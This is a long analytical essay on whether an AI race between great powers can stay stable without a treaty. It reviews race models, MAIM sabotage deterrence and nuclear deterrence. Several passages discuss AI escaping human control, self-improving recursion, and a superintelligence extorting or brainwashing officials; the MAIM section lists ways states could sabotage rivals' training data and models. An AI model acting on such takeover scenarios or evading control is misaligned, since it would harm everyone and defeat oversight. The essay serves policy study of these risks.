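The remedy depends on the kind of danger a technology creates. If it gives a few powerful states a strong incentive to attack first, better governance between states might be enough. If it lets any small group destroy a city, governments would also need to watch their own populations closely. AI could present the first problem now and the second later. A treaty between the United States and China would address their rivalry, but if training methods improve until a small company can build dangerous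 AI, governments would need to enforce the same treaty inside every country. The MIRI draft already includes some of this policing, through chip registers and restrictions on research.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Even if it is, AI may not be a black ball, and a treaty on a single technology may not take the world out of the semi-anarchic condition.

### Why rivals with AI might stay insecure

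*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, gives the fullest recent account of how AI could make great powers less safe. They argue that a country racing to build superintelligence risks being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of the AI.

People who make this case expect an intense security dilemma if governments believe that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that this kind of dilemma is especially severe when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. The two are hard to tell apart in much of AI. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can repair them, can find the same flaws in a rival's software. A government that wants the model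 only for protection has no easy way to prove it.

The balance of power would also be hard to measure. American and Soviet analysts could count each other's missile silos in satellite photographs. Analysts can count AI chips too, but a model's abilities also depend on its training methods and data, and capability tests are imprecise and often wrong. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect governments to disagree about who is ahead. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems. Two governments could then go to war because each expected to win.

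A third source of insecurity is how quickly a lead might change. If AI systems do much of the work of designing better AI systems, each advance could speed up the next, a possibility known as an intelligence explosion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. Writers since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, because a state that is falling behind may prefer to fight now. However, new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and spies may copy a breakthrough before its owner can benefit from it.

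A declining state would most fear a rival gaining a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart even efforts directed by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

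They are less sure that this fear would lead to a preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless computing. Clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might change that. They argue that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage.

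The last mechanism, which has no close nuclear equivalent, is that developers can build powerful AI faster if they neglect safety. A race therefore leaves less time and money for alignment work. It also encourages secrecy and makes joint research with a rival harder. The least cautious developer may determine how much risk everyone else bears, and there are many developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Several of the people running these projects dismissed safety concerns.

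All of this describes a race, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that it has begun. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They worry that American talk of a race will persuade China to join one. If they are right, the United States could avoid some of the instability through its own restraint, before any treaty exists.

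Rendall and colleagues accept most of the reasoning about danger and rivalry, but they also doubt that a treaty's limits on AI would last. As algorithms improve, they expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, beyond the reach of inspectors. They put more hope in joint research on AI safety and in giving the results away. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

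### A model of the race

Mathematical models can show which of these pressures depend on which assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple and influential model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

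A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because the winner's AI works with probability *s*, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. But the team has also added ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

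*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, and therefore *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If μ is at least *e* × *n*, the teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. When there are two teams and *e* and μ both equal 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams instead, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

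| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. Extra teams usually increase the risk. But when teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take big risks, so if skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk by making a weak team less likely to win.

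In the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because no team can then react to a close rival. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a small lead therefore takes few precautions. Full information is still safer than private information if μ and *e* are both low, but the order can change at other values.

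Beginning with inspections and leaving limits until later could be risky, because inspectors who told each government exactly how close its rival was might make both less careful. The MIRI draft would combine inspections with limits, so it avoids this problem as long as the limits hold. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements, building trust and merging projects as ways to escape the equilibrium.

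The model can support the claim that competition erodes safety. But its teams cannot pause and they race only once, so it cannot represent states that watch each other for decades and punish cheating.

### Safety research that adds to the danger

Safety research for everyone, the remedy that Rendall and colleagues prefer, may also lead states to deploy more powerful AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide when to deploy a risky technology as they learn more about it. Each can wait, use a cautious version, or use a more powerful version that is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. If researchers make the powerful version somewhat safer, a state that had avoided it may start using it.

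Suppose, for illustration, that the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing disaster and the powerful version has a 20% chance. Researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 10%. If that improvement persuades a state to switch from the cautious version, the state doubles its risk from 5% to 10%.

This can happen only while states are holding back from the riskiest versions. If they already use the most powerful version, making it safer reduces the danger. A large enough safety improvement also reduces the danger even if it makes states more reckless. Sharing alignment research could therefore greatly reduce the danger if it solved the problem, but increase it if it solved only part of the problem.

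In the same model, a close race can be more or less dangerous than a lopsided one. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. When they are very hostile and the gap is small, the laggard cuts corners to overtake, and the shared risk falls if it draws level.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

The model by Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, is closer to diplomacy. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace, which puts less effort into reducing risk and produces a riskier AGI. In the model, one of them is certain to develop AGI, and the first to do so gains a larger share of the benefits.

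If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both countries are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Treaty supporters describe a trap between these two cases, where neither country can safely slow down alone.

Somebody always builds AGI in this model, so a treaty could only slow the race and make it safer. The model therefore cannot represent a ban like MIRI's. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the same risks, but the US government now appears to see much less danger than the scientists who want a treaty.

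Whether the "prisoner's dilemma" label in their title fits depends on the payoffs, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the label. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values mutual restraint at 3, mutual racing at 1, racing against a restrained rival at 4, and restraint against a racing rival at 0. Like the companies in their prisoner's dilemma, the country should race whatever its rival does, since racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races.

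Now suppose its leaders conclude that racing alone might also destroy their own country, and they lower the 4 to 2. Each side would now hold back if it were confident that the other would, but would still race if it expected the other to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt call for different treaties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by cheating even when it knows its rival is complying, so the treaty needs penalties. In a stag hunt, reliable inspection may be enough. Andrea Miotti's claim that no country has an interest in uncontrollable AI implies that governments are in a stag hunt, even if they don't realize it. A newer RAND model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) similarly adds cumulative dangers, such as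 misalignment and the spread of AI to more actors, which could create conditions for cooperation.

### How long is "indefinite"?

Even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one if it never goes away. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* in every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. Over a century, that is about 37% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 90% if it is 0.1%. The figures here are illustrations, because nobody knows the yearly risk from an AI rivalry or whether it would stay the same.

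A rivalry with a constant risk cannot literally go on for ever, because catastrophe eventually ends it. The important question is whether something better is likely to end it first. Suppose that lasting stability also has a chance *q* of arriving each year. Catastrophe then comes first with probability of about

*p* / (*p* + *q*)

With *p* at 1% and *q* at 2%, that is one third. The odds can be fairly good even if nobody knows when stability will arrive, so instability with no end in sight is not certain to end badly.

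The risk might also fall over time, as governments learn to manage the technology and researchers find better safety methods. If the yearly risk starts at 2% and falls by a tenth each year, it never reaches zero, but the yearly risks add up to only about 20% however long the rivalry lasts, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. But if cheaper computing keeps bringing in new developers, the yearly risk could rise, and the constant-risk figures would be too optimistic.

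The same arithmetic applies to a treaty, because members can cheat or withdraw and inspectors can miss things. A treaty that reduced the risk from 1% a year to 0.1% would raise the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 90%, but the danger would still have no fixed end. Since a treaty could also fail some day, its supporters need to show more than that deterrence could fail. They need to show that the yearly risk under a treaty would be lower or would fall faster.

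### Eighty years without nuclear war

Rendall and colleagues call it a "statistical near-certainty" that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, a claim they base on an earlier article by Rendall. They warn that states have nonetheless come to behave as if deterrence will work for ever, and they fear that early success with AI could produce the same complacency.

Nuclear deterrence has worked for about eighty years, but that is limited evidence that it will last. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 3%, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only about 9%. At a yearly risk of 1% the chance is 45%, and at 0.1% it is 92%. The record therefore counts against a yearly risk of several per cent but does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and that difference largely determines how likely deterrence is to last the next few centuries. The evidence is also somewhat biased,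 since a large enough nuclear war would have left fewer people to study the record.

The NPT and the US-Soviet limits were in force for much of this record, so it doesn't show how the world would have fared without treaties, either. Supporters of an AI treaty can argue that these agreements helped, while opponents can argue that the world managed without the international ownership of bombs that Russell thought necessary. Both are probably right, and the second point counts against any argument that rivalry alone makes world control necessary.

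Rendall's claim is sound if the yearly risk never falls below some level above zero. This seems plausible as long as rival states keep large arsenals, because machines and leaders will sometimes make mistakes. But political change can lower the risk in ways nobody planned. For some years after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Washington and Moscow had much less reason to fight, although both still had thousands of warheads.

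### How an AI rivalry could end

The rivalry over AI could end in a treaty, the dominance of one power, stable deterrence, defences strong enough to make attack pointless, or a loss of control to AI. It might also fade if the rivals stopped being enemies, as Washington and Moscow did for a time. Governments cannot count on that, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, lower enmity reduces the danger even without a treaty.

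Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sketch four scenarios that overlap with these endings. In Off Switch and Halt, states build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them. In the US National Project, the American government races ahead and takes control of AI worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep each other's progress slow by threatening to interfere. Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of each:

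| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent. The ratings are judgements by MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty. Still, Barnett and Scher see dangers even in a halt, the option they favour. They call it difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy". Its success would depend on what researchers learned about safety while it lasted.

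One country could end the rivalry by dominating the others, but it would have to keep its lead, avoid a war in the process, turn better AI into power over other countries, and stay in control of the AI. It would also have to prevent its own officials from seizing that power. Barnett and Scher think some of these tasks look so difficult that the attempt would be unacceptably dangerous.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* reports no credible account of how Light-Touch, its scenario in which governments regulate AI companies only lightly, could be stable in the long run, because it expects governments to step in once AI matters to armies and economies. The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 fits that expectation. The present arrangement is therefore probably temporary, though something other than a treaty could replace it.

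Strong defences could in principle make the situation safe without an agreement. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because some weapons, especially biological ones, appear much easier to make than to defend against. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, are more hopeful about resilience. They propose that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. This loosely resembles the Franck Report's plan to scatter American cities, but is much easier to carry out. Resilience could reduce what an attacker gains, but it is less clear that it would protect against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

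Instability over AI may not last indefinitely, because a loss of control could end it. Two governments can distrust each other for decades while their atomic bombs sit in silos, but a race to build superintelligence would end the human rivalry if the first such system escaped control. Amodei warned that AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have more reason to worry about a bad end within a few years than about a century of tension. Indefinite instability is a more natural forecast for people who think that superintelligence is far off, or that several countries will reach similar levels and keep competing.

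Stable deterrence would contradict the treaty argument most directly, because the danger would subside even though the countries remained rivals. Barnett and Scher think the threat of sabotage could keep deterring them only while each country can monitor and damage the other's AI projects. They expect both to be possible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. The projects would also have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but not so secure that a rival government couldn't get in.

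## The case that deterrence would restore stability without a treaty

Some strategists would deliberately leave AI projects open to attack, a proposal they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect the fear of sabotage to restrain governments, much as the fear of nuclear retaliation restrained Washington and Moscow. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists James Fearon and Sarah Kreps also think that rivals could reach a stable balance without a treaty, but for different reasons. Fearon doubts that any lead in AI would let a country disarm a nuclear power. Kreps expects the danger to subside once advanced AI has arrived and governments can see what it does.

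These views don't form a single argument. A government that agreed with Fearon, for example, would have much less reason to sabotage anyone's AI.

### What each state threatens under MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when the paper came out. They argue that a government with sole control of superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that nobody else could resist. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, and they would also suffer if the government lost control of it. The rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop the project before it succeeds, and each state should expect the others to stop its own project.

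MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the balance in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating attack in return. Under MAIM, however, a country threatens to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed it, rather than to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

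A state could choose among increasingly severe measures:

1. Espionage, to find out what a rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders damage the training data, the model or the hardware, so that the AI turns out worse than its developers expected.
3. Open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or power supply.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
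5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether the milder measures are enough.

The threat deters only if the rival's project remains vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier projects are vulnerable now, because they need billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres too large and hot to move underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. States would have to deliberately preserve some of this vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and agree on ways to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. States would also tell each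 other which activities they would attack and how far they would escalate.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. They consider this the most likely way for a small lead to become a decisive advantage.

Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, protect trained models from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. The third is competitiveness. A country would still use AI widely in its economy and armed forces, and would make more of its own chips in case a war cut off supplies from Taiwan.

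The parts don't fit together perfectly. Nonproliferation faces the problem Barnett and Scher raised of how to keep terrorists out while leaving rival governments a way in. A country that buys huge numbers of chips to stay competitive may also alarm its rivals, who can't be sure it will stop short of a recursion.

### Seeing the forbidden step in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other closely enough for deterrence to work. Spies who count chips can miss an advance in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to build than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold suggests that American intelligence had not warned them. But DeepSeek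 had published a detailed report on R1's underlying model a month earlier, so inattention may explain the surprise more than secrecy does.

Arnold thinks China can spy on American AI companies more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, since American companies are lax about security and work in an open society. Chinese companies have closer ties to their government, which faces fewer limits in catching spies, although many of these companies release their models for anyone to download. If the American government knew less about Chinese AI than China knew about American AI, it might be quicker to assume the worst.

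Either side could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Arnold gives the example of a Chinese stockpile of chips for a national cloud computing service, which Washington might mistake for a bid for superintelligence. The danger of such mistakes grows with the stakes. If a government thinks that missing a real bid for dominance would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it should attack whenever it puts the chance of a real bid above 10%. If it acted on evidence that weak, nearly nine in ten of its attacks could be mistakes.

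Speed is another difficulty. Deterrence by sabotage requires that

time to detect + time to decide + time to strike < time from the forbidden step to a decisive advantage

If a rival needed three months to detect a recursion, a month to decide on a strike and a month to carry it out, it could interrupt one that took a year to produce superintelligence, but not one that took six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. David Abecassis, who also helped draft the MIRI treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a recursion could go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. The most important number is how long a recursion would take, and both sides are guessing at it because nobody has observed one.

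States could reduce the time pressure by forbidding an earlier step. But an earlier step is more likely to have innocent uses, so there would be more false alarms.

Inspection would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow it. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a step it can't see, and it would be able to see the step only after the threat had worked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and develop into a system of international verification. That could work if espionage is already good enough to support the first threats, but Arnold doubts that it is.

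### Agreeing where the line lies

A country under nuclear attack knows that an enemy has crossed a line. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) points out that AI research offers no equivalent event. A developer could hand over research to AI a little at a time, and no single step would seem worth a war. Anthropic and OpenAI have already handed over some of the work. A Chinese official who had promised to sabotage "fully autonomous" research would have to decide how little human involvement counted as full autonomy.

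Forbidding certain capabilities would not solve the problem. Abecassis notes that training a model to be good at programming will probably make it better at AI research too, and that its developers can't predict by how much. They can also improve the model considerably after the main training run.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Delaney adds that Russia cannot know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

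These examples support only part of the argument. Both are vague mainly about the response. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and a jet is either inside another country's airspace or outside it. Under MAIM, governments could also disagree about whether the forbidden event had happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that small early attacks could serve as warnings to a rival that it had gone too far. A warning works only if the victim knows it was attacked, and roughly by whom and why. Covert sabotage is the safest kind of sabotage partly because it hides these facts. When Wildeford and Delaney object that AI attacks are hard to trace, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. This is true of an attack meant to wreck a project, but not of one meant as a warning.

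Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, distinguishes threats that enforce well-defined safety standards from pre-emptive strikes that occur partly because no such standards exist. The first kind, which he prefers, would be easier to understand, but states would first have to agree on the standards. Abecassis would base deterrence on advanced chip factories and large concentrations of compute, which are easier to see than a recursion. This is close to the MIRI treaty, which includes limits on chips and a threat of force against violators.

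MAIM's supporters partly agree. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its minimal forms need no new treaty but that its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They hope MAIM will prevent a destabilising project for some years, until states can move to something more reliable. Because MAIM is meant to be temporary, the objection that small yearly risks add up applies less strongly, but this also makes it mainly a way to gain time for an agreement.

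### Striking without starting a war

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, defines a preventive attack as action to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict or to remove a threat. The targets could include data centres, power lines, chip factories and AI researchers. He thinks American and Chinese nuclear weapons would discourage a large physical attack on either country's AI industry. A nuclear response would be very unlikely below some level of damage, but neither side can be certain where that level is.

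This makes the power grid an awkward example for Hendrycks and Khoja. If the vague American threat has kept rivals from attacking the grid, it may also deter attacks on an American data centre's power supply. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point about the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The Iranian comparison has the same weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

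Quieter attacks are less likely to start a war, but they may not stop an AI project. Developers track a model's performance during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work without halting it, though he admits the sample is small.

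How reliable would sabotage have to be? Let *d* be the chance that it stops a project. Let *B* be what a government gains over showing restraint if its project succeeds, and *C* what it loses over showing restraint if sabotage stops it. The threat deters when

*d* × *C* > (1 − *d*) × *B*, or *d* > *B* / (*B* + *C*)

Sabotage has to work more than half the time if *B* and *C* are equal, and more than 90% of the time if *B* is nine times *C*. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as worldwide dominance, which makes *B* enormous and makes it harder for their threat of sabotage to be a sufficient deterrent.

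*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raises an even harder problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or suffers a successful attack, so *C* is close to zero and the government may as well continue. The reply is that a state under threat would lose more than the project. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its defiance would give rivals grounds for harsher measures. This raises *C*, but mostly through the upper part of the ladder, where the risk of war is greatest. Abecassis likewise concludes that if sabotage can only delay a project, deterrence has to depend on punishing the country, which is more dangerous.

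Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Fear and poor information could lead to a preventive attack even if nobody had written about deterrence, and agreed signals might make that less likely. They also reject the charge by Rehman and his co-authors that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", a description they think fits the bid for dominance better. Their answer makes a persuasive case for clearer communication, but a weaker case that governments will hold back.

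Delaney has tried to estimate how likely the dynamic is, assuming that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it attacks effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

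The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could mean a continued race under attack or a major war. They also imply a 58% chance that China never carries out an effective attack. These are rough judgements by one researcher, who takes MAIM seriously but gives it only a one-in-four chance of working.

China might not want to attack at all. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Attacks would then be counterproductive. Citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, Mueller also raises the possibility that a state which already had advanced AI would strike to preserve its lead. MAIM offers little protection against this, because a successful developer may have better means of attack and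 defence than the rivals who failed to stop it.

Other RAND researchers would rather deter the sabotage. Mueller's options are to protect AI projects, threaten retaliation, or offer rivals reassurance and rewards. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry more resilient as part of their plan to get through the transition. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Much of this is incompatible with MAIM, because a well-protected data centre is hard to sabotage, and a rival that sees the protection going up may attack while it still can.

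### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Much of the urgency behind MAIM comes from the fear that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Fearon thinks this very unlikely. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a much weaker country can make itself too dangerous to invade. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely overthrow its government. Fearon expects a country made vastly richer by AI to face the same obstacle.

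To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in one attack or build a nearly perfect defence.

Submarines are the usual reason for thinking that such an attack would fail. The attacker would have to find them all and destroy them at about the same time, along with any other nuclear forces. AI might be brilliant at combining sensor data, but the sensors, missiles and people would all have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale. Fearon mentions a suggestion by Andrew Lim that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. This would suit China less well, because Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep. States could also hide weapons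 on the seabed.

Mobile missiles on land present a similar problem because their crews can move them, surround them with decoys and choose routes at random. Even a superintelligence that knew everything about a general's habits couldn't predict a route chosen by a private coin toss. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, who argues that some calculations needed to find hidden forces may be too complex for any computer.

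Destroying every one of many targets is difficult, even when each attack is very likely to succeed. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt were independent, the chance of destroying all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average one launcher would survive, which could be enough to destroy a city. But the attempts may not be independent. A breakthrough in detection could expose every launcher at once, or a fault in the attacker's software could ruin the whole operation. Fearon argues that the attacker could not reliably estimate the odds.

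He is even more doubtful about missile defence. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway around the earth in orbit can change course unpredictably. Large numbers of them, mixed with decoys, would be extremely hard to track. Even a perfect shield would not stop nuclear bombs from arriving by other routes, such as underwater drones or drug-smuggling networks. A country can smuggle weapons deep into enemy territory, as Ukraine did with the drones that attacked Russian airfields in 2025.

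To guard against hacking, Fearon suggests isolating nuclear command systems more rigorously from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and codes printed on paper.

Many of these countermeasures are themselves dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities would be vulnerable to theft and accidents. To prevent hacking, a state might program missiles to ignore all orders after launch, which would make a mistaken launch impossible to reverse. Fearon acknowledges that restoring deterrence could involve an expensive and risky arms race. Strategic stability requires that rivals gain nothing by striking first or by rushing to build up arms, so preserving deterrence would not be enough to achieve it.

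Fearon also accepts that AI could make a difference in lesser conflicts, for example by helping China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. New countermeasures take time to build, but so do new weapons. A country with a small arsenal may have less time to respond than one with thousands of warheads.

The fear of a first strike that Rendall and colleagues describe would remain a problem in a crisis, even though such a strike may be impossible. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely even if AI improved its odds of success. He is more concerned that each side might strike because it expected the other to, and he proposes making nuclear forces harder to destroy. But leaders have to believe that this would work, and some may not, especially if they think they are dealing with a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also mention the more dangerous response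 of letting machines make launch decisions, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did.

A more fundamental objection is that humans may be unable to predict what a superintelligence could do. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, cited by Rendall and colleagues, credit it with powers traditionally ascribed to gods. Rendall and colleagues add that asking whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that if anything is possible, no policy is worth discussing, and that no country should want such a power because it couldn't trust its own leaders with it. He concedes that countermeasures would probably fail against an AI that could brainwash or extort the people in charge of nuclear weapons.

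Fearon's argument is strongest against the idea that the first country to build advanced AI could safely conquer the others. It does little to address the risk of an AI escaping control, on which he has no considered view. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. If he is right, rivals have less reason to attack each other's AI projects, but they may still build something that harms everyone.

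Fearon's case weakens the claim that only a treaty can prevent war, but a smaller prize for winning would also remove one of the main reasons for refusing to sign one.

### Whether the danger would pass when advanced AI arrives

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Governments know something powerful may be coming, but they can't tell how close their rivals are or what those rivals intend, so they are likely to assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. In her view, a quick and fairly open transition to AGI could be safer than a slow and secretive one.

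AGI might also reduce the uncertainty directly. Kreps imagines systems that simulate how a blockade or sanctions would affect the other side and warn leaders about consequences they had overlooked. Governments and companies could build their own systems but agree on common ways to test them and present their results. If rivals received similar forecasts, they might be less likely to end up in a war neither wanted. Participation would be voluntary, and no international agency would be in charge.

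The proposal depends on companies disclosing enough about test results and compute for rivals to follow their progress, without having to reveal their designs or data. Kreps acknowledges that a country could lose an advantage by being open while its rival stayed secretive, and that China might see benefits in secrecy. She hopes states would proceed in small steps that others could check, for example by monitoring energy use or auditing hardware. But these checks are forms of verification, and a secretive rival would have the same reasons to refuse them as under a treaty.

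Brundage's chapter in the same collection gives the main objection to speed. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies that used to keep a finished model for many months before release were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks in 2025. Better testing methods may explain some of the change, but Brundage attributes part of it to competition. A faster race could therefore shorten the ambiguous period but also make the resulting AI less safe.

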